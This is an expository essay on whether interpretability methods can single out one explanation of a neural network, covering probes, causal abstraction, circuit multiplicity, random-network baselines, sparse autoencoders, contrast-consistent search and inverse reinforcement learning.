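A limit on how much computation a decoding rule may use would exclude the WordStar rule, because anyone who applies that rule has to run WordStar. Aaronson pointed out that complexity theorists had faced the same difficulty. They call a problem *tractable*, and put it in the class P, if some program solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They wanted to define the hardest problems in P as those to which every other problem in P reduces. But if the reduction may use as much time as P allows, every problem in P counts as one of the hardest, because the reduction can solve the original problem itself without using the supposedly hard one.

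They solved this by making the reduction weaker than the problems it connects. One common choice limits its working memory to roughly the logarithm of the input's length, or on the order of 20 bits for a million-bit input. Aaronson concluded that claiming a waterfall is equivalent to a chess program is meaningful only if someone can demonstrate the equivalence with a method too weak to solve either problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts the same condition.

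This also gives the right answer about the pocket calculator. Suppose the decoding rule must translate one digit at a time, using one fixed table for the keys and another for the display. Such a rule can't add, because it can't carry from one digit to the next. In 4999 + 1, for example, the first digit of the sum is 5 because of a carry that starts at the last digit. If the calculator gives correct sums under this rule, the carrying must have happened inside the calculator. A similar limit excludes the joint labelling under which an XOR device seemed to copy its first input.

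Limits on how much computation a decoding rule may use work best for problems that come in all sizes. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take something like 10<sup>60</sup> steps, but because that number is fixed, the problem formally counts as tractable. Aaronson acknowledged this difficulty but replied that such absurd constants seldom occur in practice. An interpreter also has to choose a suitable limit for each problem. Allowing only digit-by-digit translation is right for addition but would be too strict for a computer that encrypts its data.

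### Requiring natural properties

Another proposal is that a decoding rule should refer only to natural physical properties, such as voltage or temperature, and not to miscellaneous collections like s1, s3, s5 and s7. The philosopher David Lewis thought some properties were objectively more natural than others, and that we should measure simplicity in a language whose basic words name the more natural ones. If he was right, that would also settle which language to measure a rule's length in.

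Chalmers's doubts about drawing such a line apply here, and a strict line would exclude computers with virtual memory. The restriction limits the decoding rule's inputs but not what the rule does with them, so it also allows the clock that lists primes, since hours are natural enough inputs.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) proposes a "robust mapping account", on which a system performs a computation only if its physical states carry the information that the computational description attributes to them, and its physical changes account for the computational steps. The mapping between the physical and computational descriptions must not do any of the computing. The waterfall and the clock both fail this condition. It seems the right condition to aim for, but an investigator still has to decide how much recoding is harmless, which turns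 out to be hard for neural networks.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers who study neural networks first met the problem with *probes*, small programs trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, either the network or the probe may have computed the property.

In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, then trained probes to predict either these tags or parts of speech. The tags played no part in the network's training, so a probe could predict them well only by memorising which tag went with which word. On one layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe, which just takes weighted sums of activations, identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy and random tags with about 71%. A probe with a hidden layer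 also scored about 97% on parts of speech, but about 93% on random tags. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Other researchers proposed measuring the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy, or how compactly a probe lets one describe the labels. None of these proposals won general acceptance. Probes may also detect information that the network never uses, so many researchers turned to methods that change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

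### Swapping activations

*Causal abstraction* compares a network with a proposed algorithm by intervening on both in corresponding ways. A common test is the *hierarchical equality* task. The network receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm works out whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), then whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and then whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

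*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, describes a hand-built network that follows this algorithm. Two of its neurons compute ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) and ReLU($x_2 - x_1$), where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the first pair of objects. The activations are equal exactly when the two objects are equal, so an investigator can read $B_1$ from these two neurons alone.

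In trained networks, the information is usually spread over many neurons. The investigator then needs an *alignment map* $\varphi$, which turns the activations of a layer into the same number of new coordinates and can also be run backwards. She assigns some of the coordinates to $B_2$. Next she runs the network on a *base* input whose first pair matches and whose second doesn't, so the right answer is no, and on a *source* input whose second pair does match. She takes the $B_2$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and turns the mixture back into activations:

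$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{source}})_{B_2},\ \varphi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The network then finishes its calculation from $h'$. If it follows the algorithm, its answer should change to yes. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Investigators seldom know a good map in advance, so they train one by gradient descent to get as many swaps right as possible, then test it on new inputs. In an earlier study, Geiger and others couldn't align a trained network with the algorithm by sorting the network's neurons into groups, but succeeded once they let the map rotate the activations.

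### Any algorithm for any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map must be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment always exists under five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
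2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, there are some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. The theorem is therefore closer to Putnam's claim about systems with fixed inputs and outputs than to his claim about stones. Sutter and colleagues argue that the other assumptions are realistic for language models. For example, they prove that a language model with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, although their proof ignores the rounding that occurs in real computers.

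The proof works through the network one layer at a time. We can list the inputs, so we can also list all the activation patterns that could occur in a layer, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. There are more real numbers than any list can contain, so the map can give each pattern a different number in *every* coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole pattern. To read $B_2$, the decoding rule uses its coordinate to look up the pattern, which preserves everything about the input and any earlier swaps, and then computes the value the algorithm would give $B_2$.

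After a swap, the $B_2$ coordinate identifies the source and the leftover coordinates identify the base. This mixture never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can turn it back into any activations that aren't already assigned. The coordinates determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap. If it would answer yes, for example, the third assumption guarantees that some activations lead the rest of the network to answer yes. Tiny changes to those activations don't alter the answer, so there are uncountably many that work. Only countably many are already assigned, so the map can always use one that is free.

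To write down this map, someone would have to run the algorithm on every mixture and record the answer. The interpreter labelled the waterfall's final states in the same way. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

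### Experiments with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train some maps, starting with a small network that had learned the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. An investigator could take this as a sign that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. But with more powerful non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

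They also applied the same method to random, untrained networks as a control. The most complex maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on inputs they had not been trained on, so they had not simply memorised the examples.

Sutter and colleagues' second task was *indirect object identification*, in which a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Only the two larger models ever learned the task, but with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached 100% accuracy.

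A network can pass the test for following an algorithm even when it can't do the task. When nobody swaps anything, $\varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1}$ cancel out, so the untrained network answers as badly as it would without them. It gives the right names only after a swap, when $\varphi^{-1}$ can output activations that happen to produce them. The untrained network's activations preserve information about the sentence, but the network has no procedure for choosing the right name, so that procedure must come from the map.

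The results changed as the largest model was trained:

| Alignment map | Accuracy over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The model itself started to learn the task at around step 3,000, and as it did more of the computation, simpler maps became sufficient. This suggests that investigators should ask how simple a successful map can be, not only whether one exists. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map's results are more informative, but say they can't formally justify it.

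In a further experiment, the maps had low accuracy on sentences whose names hadn't appeared in the maps' training examples. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find "who gave it" in the model's activations.

### The case for linear maps

A linear map can rotate and reflect the activations but can't make comparisons or look up names, so it can do much less of the task itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and factual recall in language models. Neuroscientists often assume that brains also encode information linearly, because the next group of neurons can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

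But networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no general reason to expect them to store everything linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a list of activations stored which symbol it was, while its size stored the symbol's position in the sequence. A linear map can't separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Some of these models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle.

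Whether a representation is linear can depend on how the investigator labels it. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and needed non-linear probes to read the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were enough if each piece was labelled by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether it was black or white. The non-linear probes had to translate between the two labellings, which the network hadn't needed to do.

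Even linear maps may do part of the task themselves. A rotation of $d$ activations has $d(d-1)/2$ adjustable numbers, which is 120 for the small equality network but 523,776 for a layer of 1,024 activations, the width of the largest Pythia model in these experiments. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of it.

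### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless. On their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. If the class contains every map, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network as if it were running the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains what the network does.

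They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the hierarchical equality task that has only two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ holds the final answer, computed in one step from all four objects. Neither variable records whether the second pair matches, but an interpreter can recover this by checking whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. Under a permissive enough map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. To change $B_1$ alone, an experimenter must set $D_1$ to a fixed value and rewire $D_2$ so that it responds only to the second pair.

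The choice of map also affects what we can say the circuit represents. If a state gets its content from its causal role, as many philosophers think, then anyone who uses a map to find $B_2$ in the circuit has also found a representation of "the second pair matches". Allowing any map would therefore give every network a great many representations. One could avoid this by deciding what the network represents on some other basis, or by requiring maps to be natural. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that neither restriction follows from the idea that causal explanation is about control, since even a contrived map gives perfect control.

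Their own answer is that explanations should help us predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child compares shapes and faces by using the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$, we can expect her to manage shapes and arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived map gives us no reason to expect this, because it has no entry for arrows. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

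This gives investigators a reason to restrict maps that doesn't depend on a theory of natural properties. It is also a considerable concession, because "the network implements this algorithm" in the minimal sense means little more than that the network gives the right outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard are somewhat reassured that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn. That difficulty arose with one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, and they had no comparable trouble with the other algorithms.

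Success on new inputs isn't enough by itself, either. The maps for untrained equality networks worked on new inputs because a sufficiently powerful map, like a network, can learn a general method of comparing objects. The random-network control detects these maps, and the test with new names detects maps that have memorised their examples. An alignment is much more convincing if it works on new names in the trained network and fails in an untrained one.

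## Competing explanations of the same neural network

Allowing only simple alignment maps would rule out the contrived readings that Sutter and colleagues constructed, but a network may still have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation made of ordinary logic gates. A great many of these explanations passed tests that interpretability researchers already relied on.

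### Every explanation of a small network

The main example is a network that has learned XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has a few neurons in the layers between input and output. There are only four possible inputs, so it is clear what the network does. The question is which logic gates it uses to compute the output, and which neurons act as those gates.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A *circuit* is a part of a network that someone claims produces a given behaviour. The investigator deletes neurons and connections, and keeps what remains if it still gives the right output for all four inputs. She then tries to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate. A reading passes if the neuron's activations always match the gate's output.

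Méloux and colleagues studied a network whose whole behaviour fits in a table with four rows. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, each with an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

The same network has so many readings partly because its activations aren't binary. Whether a neuron computes AND or OR can depend on where the investigator puts the cut-off between 0 and 1, as with Shagrir's three-level gate. In a circuit with several such neurons, the investigator can choose a cut-off for each one.

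The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The investigator creates a *mapping* by assigning each of the algorithm's variables to a group of neurons. A mapping is perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, and minimal if every neuron in it is needed. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect minimal mappings.

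As the networks grew, the median number of explanations that passed rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, presumably because computing more functions leaves less spare capacity, but it didn't remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

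### Which of the rivals conflict

Many of these explanations are compatible. Reading a neuron as OR under one cut-off doesn't conflict with reading it as AND under another. Two circuits can also both be real, as in an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). A network has one binary input, X, and two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy X. The output is "A or B". Someone who deletes B finds that A alone gives the right output, and someone who deletes A finds the same about B. These findings conflict only if each person claims to have found the only mechanism.

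Intervening on the network settles that disagreement. If X is 0 and an experimenter forces A to 1, the network outputs 1. If only B mattered, it would output 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the claim that only A matters in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both nodes is left. A preference for small circuits would have excluded this correct explanation and left the other two tied, and only a further preference that treated A and B differently could have broken the tie.

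Rival algorithms can conflict more seriously. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and another is to check for "only the first" and "only the second". They need different internal variables:

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
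| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a network has only two hidden neurons, and they compute "at least one" and "both", it can't be using the other algorithm. Each neuron has the same value for inputs 0, 1 as for 1, 0, so nothing after them can depend on which input was the 1. A wider network could run both algorithms side by side. Each mapping would then describe a real part of the computation, but neither alone would fully explain how the network gets its answer.

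A series of blog posts called *Which Circuit Is It?* followed up the enumeration with a similar XOR network. Several circuits answered all four inputs correctly, so the experimenters added noise and tried inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* notes that these tests couldn't separate the two leading circuits. In another network, trained with almost no noise, one circuit was more robust to noise and a different one did better on distant inputs. Interventions helped distinguish the circuits, and comparing what would have happened under other conditions helped further. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that these comparisons identified a best set of neurons. But circuits that connected those neurons in different ways all got the same score.

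In further experiments with small networks and logic functions, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that widening the hidden layers greatly increased the number of equivalent circuits, and that simpler tasks left more redundant ones. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. It is unclear how far these results apply to a large language model, whose width suggests more competing explanations but whose complex tasks suggest fewer. The experiments show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being unique, but they don't establish how many rivals any particular explanation of a large model has.

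### Whether there has to be one true account

A pragmatist would say that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network, even if others do so equally well. Méloux and colleagues took this view seriously in their original study. For example, if a developer wants to stop a model from repeating private addresses and finds a circuit whose removal does so, it needn't matter that removing another circuit would also work.

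But the choice between explanations does matter when they predict different results in cases the developer cares about. With A and B, someone who believed A was the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the network to fail once A was removed. A pragmatist who wants correct predictions about damage, editing and unfamiliar inputs therefore has to rule out many of the same explanations as someone looking for the one true algorithm.

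*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this exact. Investigators first choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The questions might include "what would the network output if we set this activation to zero?" The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

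Here $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen range, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest $L$, perhaps up to a known symmetry. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues accept that no explanation is best for every purpose, but they hold that one can be objectively best once investigators have made these three choices. They also point out that anyone who believes in a single true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

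One choice is the level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that choosing different high-level variables gives different interpretations. These differences are harmless, like those between two diagrams of the same radio.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want more than predictive success. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Besides fitting the existing data, a good explanation should connect observations that otherwise seem unrelated, appeal to general laws where it can, and be simple. It should also be *fruitful*, which means that it fits data nobody had when they proposed it, and *hard to vary*, which means that nobody can easily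 adjust it to absorb an awkward result. They define an explanation $E$ as hard to vary if small edits to it always lower the score

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures how complex $E$ is.

Suppose an explanation gives each prediction a probability of 95%, and 19 out of 20 experiments turn out as it predicted. Adding an exception to cover the twentieth improves the fit by log<sub>2</sub>(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2 bits. If stating the exception takes 10 bits, the score falls by 5.8 bits, so the exception isn't worth adding. An explanation with a separate clause for every neuron would often score higher with some of its clauses removed.

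Ayonrinde and Jaburi's motivating case is a dispute about small networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks represent the rearrangements as matrices, while Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort the rearrangements into families called cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that both explanations of the same model seemed valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent.

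In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. They turned their fuller explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. For rearrangements of five objects, the proof took a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend proofs of this kind because a short proof is possible only if the explanation captures something systematic about the network.

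Explanatory virtues don't always identify a single best explanation. Many of the small XOR network's incompatible circuits were both accurate and minimal, and simplicity favours the wrong answers about A and B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish several kinds of simplicity, which may rank explanations differently. Fruitfulness seems the most useful virtue here because it leads the investigator to collect new data from the network, including the results of interventions.

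### Methods that find structure where nothing was learned

Researchers who find several explanations of a trained network at least know that the network has learned something to explain. Sutter and colleagues also applied the same method to an untrained network, a test that shows how much of a result would have appeared without training.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods for making pictures that highlight the pixels thought to matter most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redrew the pictures. The pictures from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. These methods were largely tracing edges in the photograph, so they could highlight the outline of a bird, which looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird", regardless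 of what the network had learned. Other methods, including simple gradients, passed the test.

Researchers later ran into the same problem with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant, and all but a few of the $f_i$ are zero for any input. Researchers interpret a direction by looking at the texts that make its $f_i$ large. If these are all contracts, they might label it "legal language". To save time, they often have a language model write the label, then score how well the label predicts which other texts will activate the direction.

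In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on the same models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for the autoencoders' features got similar scores for trained and random models. The autoencoders also reconstructed both sets of activations about equally well.

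The labels could still be correct. A random network gives similar activations each time it receives the word "Tuesday", so a dictionary can have a direction that is correctly labelled "Tuesday". But the regularity comes from the text, and the network has learned nothing about days of the week. The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title, which is about the metrics, seems closer to what the experiments support. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines and measuring how abstract a feature is, since a random network is unlikely to have a direction for something like sarcasm.

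*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the trained language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Some versions had random directions in their dictionaries, and others had a random pattern of when the directions became active. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and were about as good at editing the model's behaviour. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features. Training still set the rest of each partly random autoencoder, so those versions weren't completely arbitrary, but their results show that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses.

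*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

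Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose a test that compares a trained network with $B$ random versions of it. The investigator applies the same method to all of them and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The method doesn't require retraining the model, so it takes fairly little compute.

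They tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random versions each time. In the language model BERT, probes on every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance, but no layer was clearly better than its random counterparts. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were clearly better than their random counterparts. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small Pythia model. The model's initial word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random versions.

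This control can make a network seem to have learned less than it has. The trained network may still use information that survives random layers, and Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn against concluding that most of BERT's layers lack information about parts of speech. In the sentiment experiment, the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. The control shows only that a probe's success over guessing isn't enough to establish what training added.

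Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that many of the improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. This is their answer to interpretability researchers who might object that these failures call for better methods rather than more statistics. They don't ask for statistical tests in exploratory work, which aims only to generate hypotheses.

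If a method does better on a trained network than on random ones, it has picked up something learned in training. This control can't always decide between rival explanations, however, since both algorithms for XOR could pass it.

### A test for knowledge that any feature can pass

A language model may produce a false sentence even though its activations contain the information needed to correct it. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a model "knows" without giving the investigator's own answers to anything. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question $q$ into two statements. For "Is Paris in France?", $x^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^-$ is the question followed by "No". A probe $p$ reads the model's activations for each statement and gives a number between 0 and 1, which Burns and colleagues interpreted as the probability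 that the statement is true. Training reduces the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes outputting 0.5 every time, which would also meet this condition. A probe that identifies the true answer can satisfy both terms, since exactly one of the two answers is right.

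So does every other yes-or-no property of a question. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues gave a short proof. Take any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions a city. Now let

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The first term becomes $[h(q) - h(q)]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0, and the total is the lowest possible. The method answers a question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which both equal $h(q)$ here. The probe would answer yes to "Is Rome in France?" because the question mentions a city.

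The proof assumes that the probe can work out $h$ from the activations. Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, which can find only features that are easy to read from them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether truth stands out among these features by adding "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes often learned to detect which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, they often learned to detect her opinion instead.

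Stricter consistency tests would exclude some features that could be mistaken for the model's beliefs. For example, "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris outside France?" need opposite answers, so a feature that only detects the mention of a city would fail. But Alice's beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own, and tracking what she would say can help a model predict text. Consistency alone therefore wouldn't determine whose beliefs a method had found. Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to persist in future methods that use no correct answers.

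### Circuits in language models

Someone who claims to have found a mechanism in a full language model has to address both problems. The result might have appeared without the mechanism, and a different mechanism might explain it just as well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) combined several tests to support the claim that circuits which look quite different are doing the same thing. The model's task is to continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C again, it should output D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed sample. An automated method then removed the connections that seemed to matter least. They did three runs for each combination of five Pythia models and five kinds of input, which produced 75 circuits.

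The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other results suggest that the models copy rare and common words by similar mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. A core that most of the bands shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping internal activations between bands left the behaviour intact. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, so much of the variety seems to come from the search method.

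To check that these tests could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small networks that had to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue and answer from memory when they saw another. Removing components directly confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. This control makes the negative result about word frequency much more convincing, but it doesn't rule out differences too small for the tests to detect, or differences in the features that individual components use.

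The scoring method also matters. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Their conclusion may not hold for every task or method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the defensible choices an analyst could make and found that the resulting circuits couldn't replace one another.

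*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined a finding by the interpretability company Goodfire that 18 neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B affected its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*. The answer was Scar, but a model has to identify Simba first. When Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. It stayed at 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. The random neurons are a good control for the effect of damage in general, but they don't show whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether removing a different set would have the same effect.

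Yavuz's first experiment shows another possibility that a comparison with random neurons can't rule out. In a smaller model, he chose 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about *other* capitals changed little. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons apparently supplied a constant signal that the model relied on, with no information specific to Paris.

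He then wrote chains of questions like the *Lion King* riddle and tested them on three small models. For each chain, he copied in the activations of 12 chosen neurons from the simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate step. The models then began their answers with that step, such as "Simba", in 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 chains respectively. Copying the activations of random neurons never changed an answer. But copying activations from an unrelated chain also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of the effect came from disrupting the model rather than inserting the intermediate step.

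A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, one model needed only four neurons to prefer "Simba", while the other two needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 chains where the whole group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it too. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 chains) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. In the other nine confident chains, any two effective subsets shared at least one neuron. The shared neurons may not be necessary, though, because he searched for alternatives only among the 12 neurons he had selected.

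## Inferring goals from behaviour

Someone who studies a circuit can look inside the network. Often, though, people have to work out what a system is trying to do from its actions alone, and rival explanations are a problem there too. Suppose an agent always turns left at a junction. Its *policy*, the rule that gives its action in each situation, has a single entry, "turn left". A *reward function* scores outcomes, and so states what the agent is trying to achieve. At least three combinations of values and decision rule fit this agent:

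| How the agent chooses | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the option with the higher value | 1 | 0 |
| Minimiser: takes the option with the lower value | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed rule: turns left regardless of the values | anything | anything |

An agent that always turns left could be a maximiser that likes going left, a minimiser that likes going right but always does the opposite of what it likes, or an agent that follows a fixed rule regardless of what it likes. All three behave identically, so watching for longer doesn't help to tell them apart. An observer who only wants to predict the next turn can use whichever explanation is easiest. But an observer who wants to help the agent should leave it alone if it is the maximiser and steer it to the right if it is the minimiser.

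### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and a training procedure searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell suggested using it to teach machines skills from expert demonstrations and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

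Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which rules out a system that minimises its reward or follows a fixed rule regardless of reward. Many reward functions still fit, including one that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This preference is sensible, but the researchers chose it and did not infer it from the behaviour.

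Reward functions that do distinguish between policies can also be hard to tell apart. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied what one can add to a reward function without changing the best policy. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. For every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, one can add

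$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

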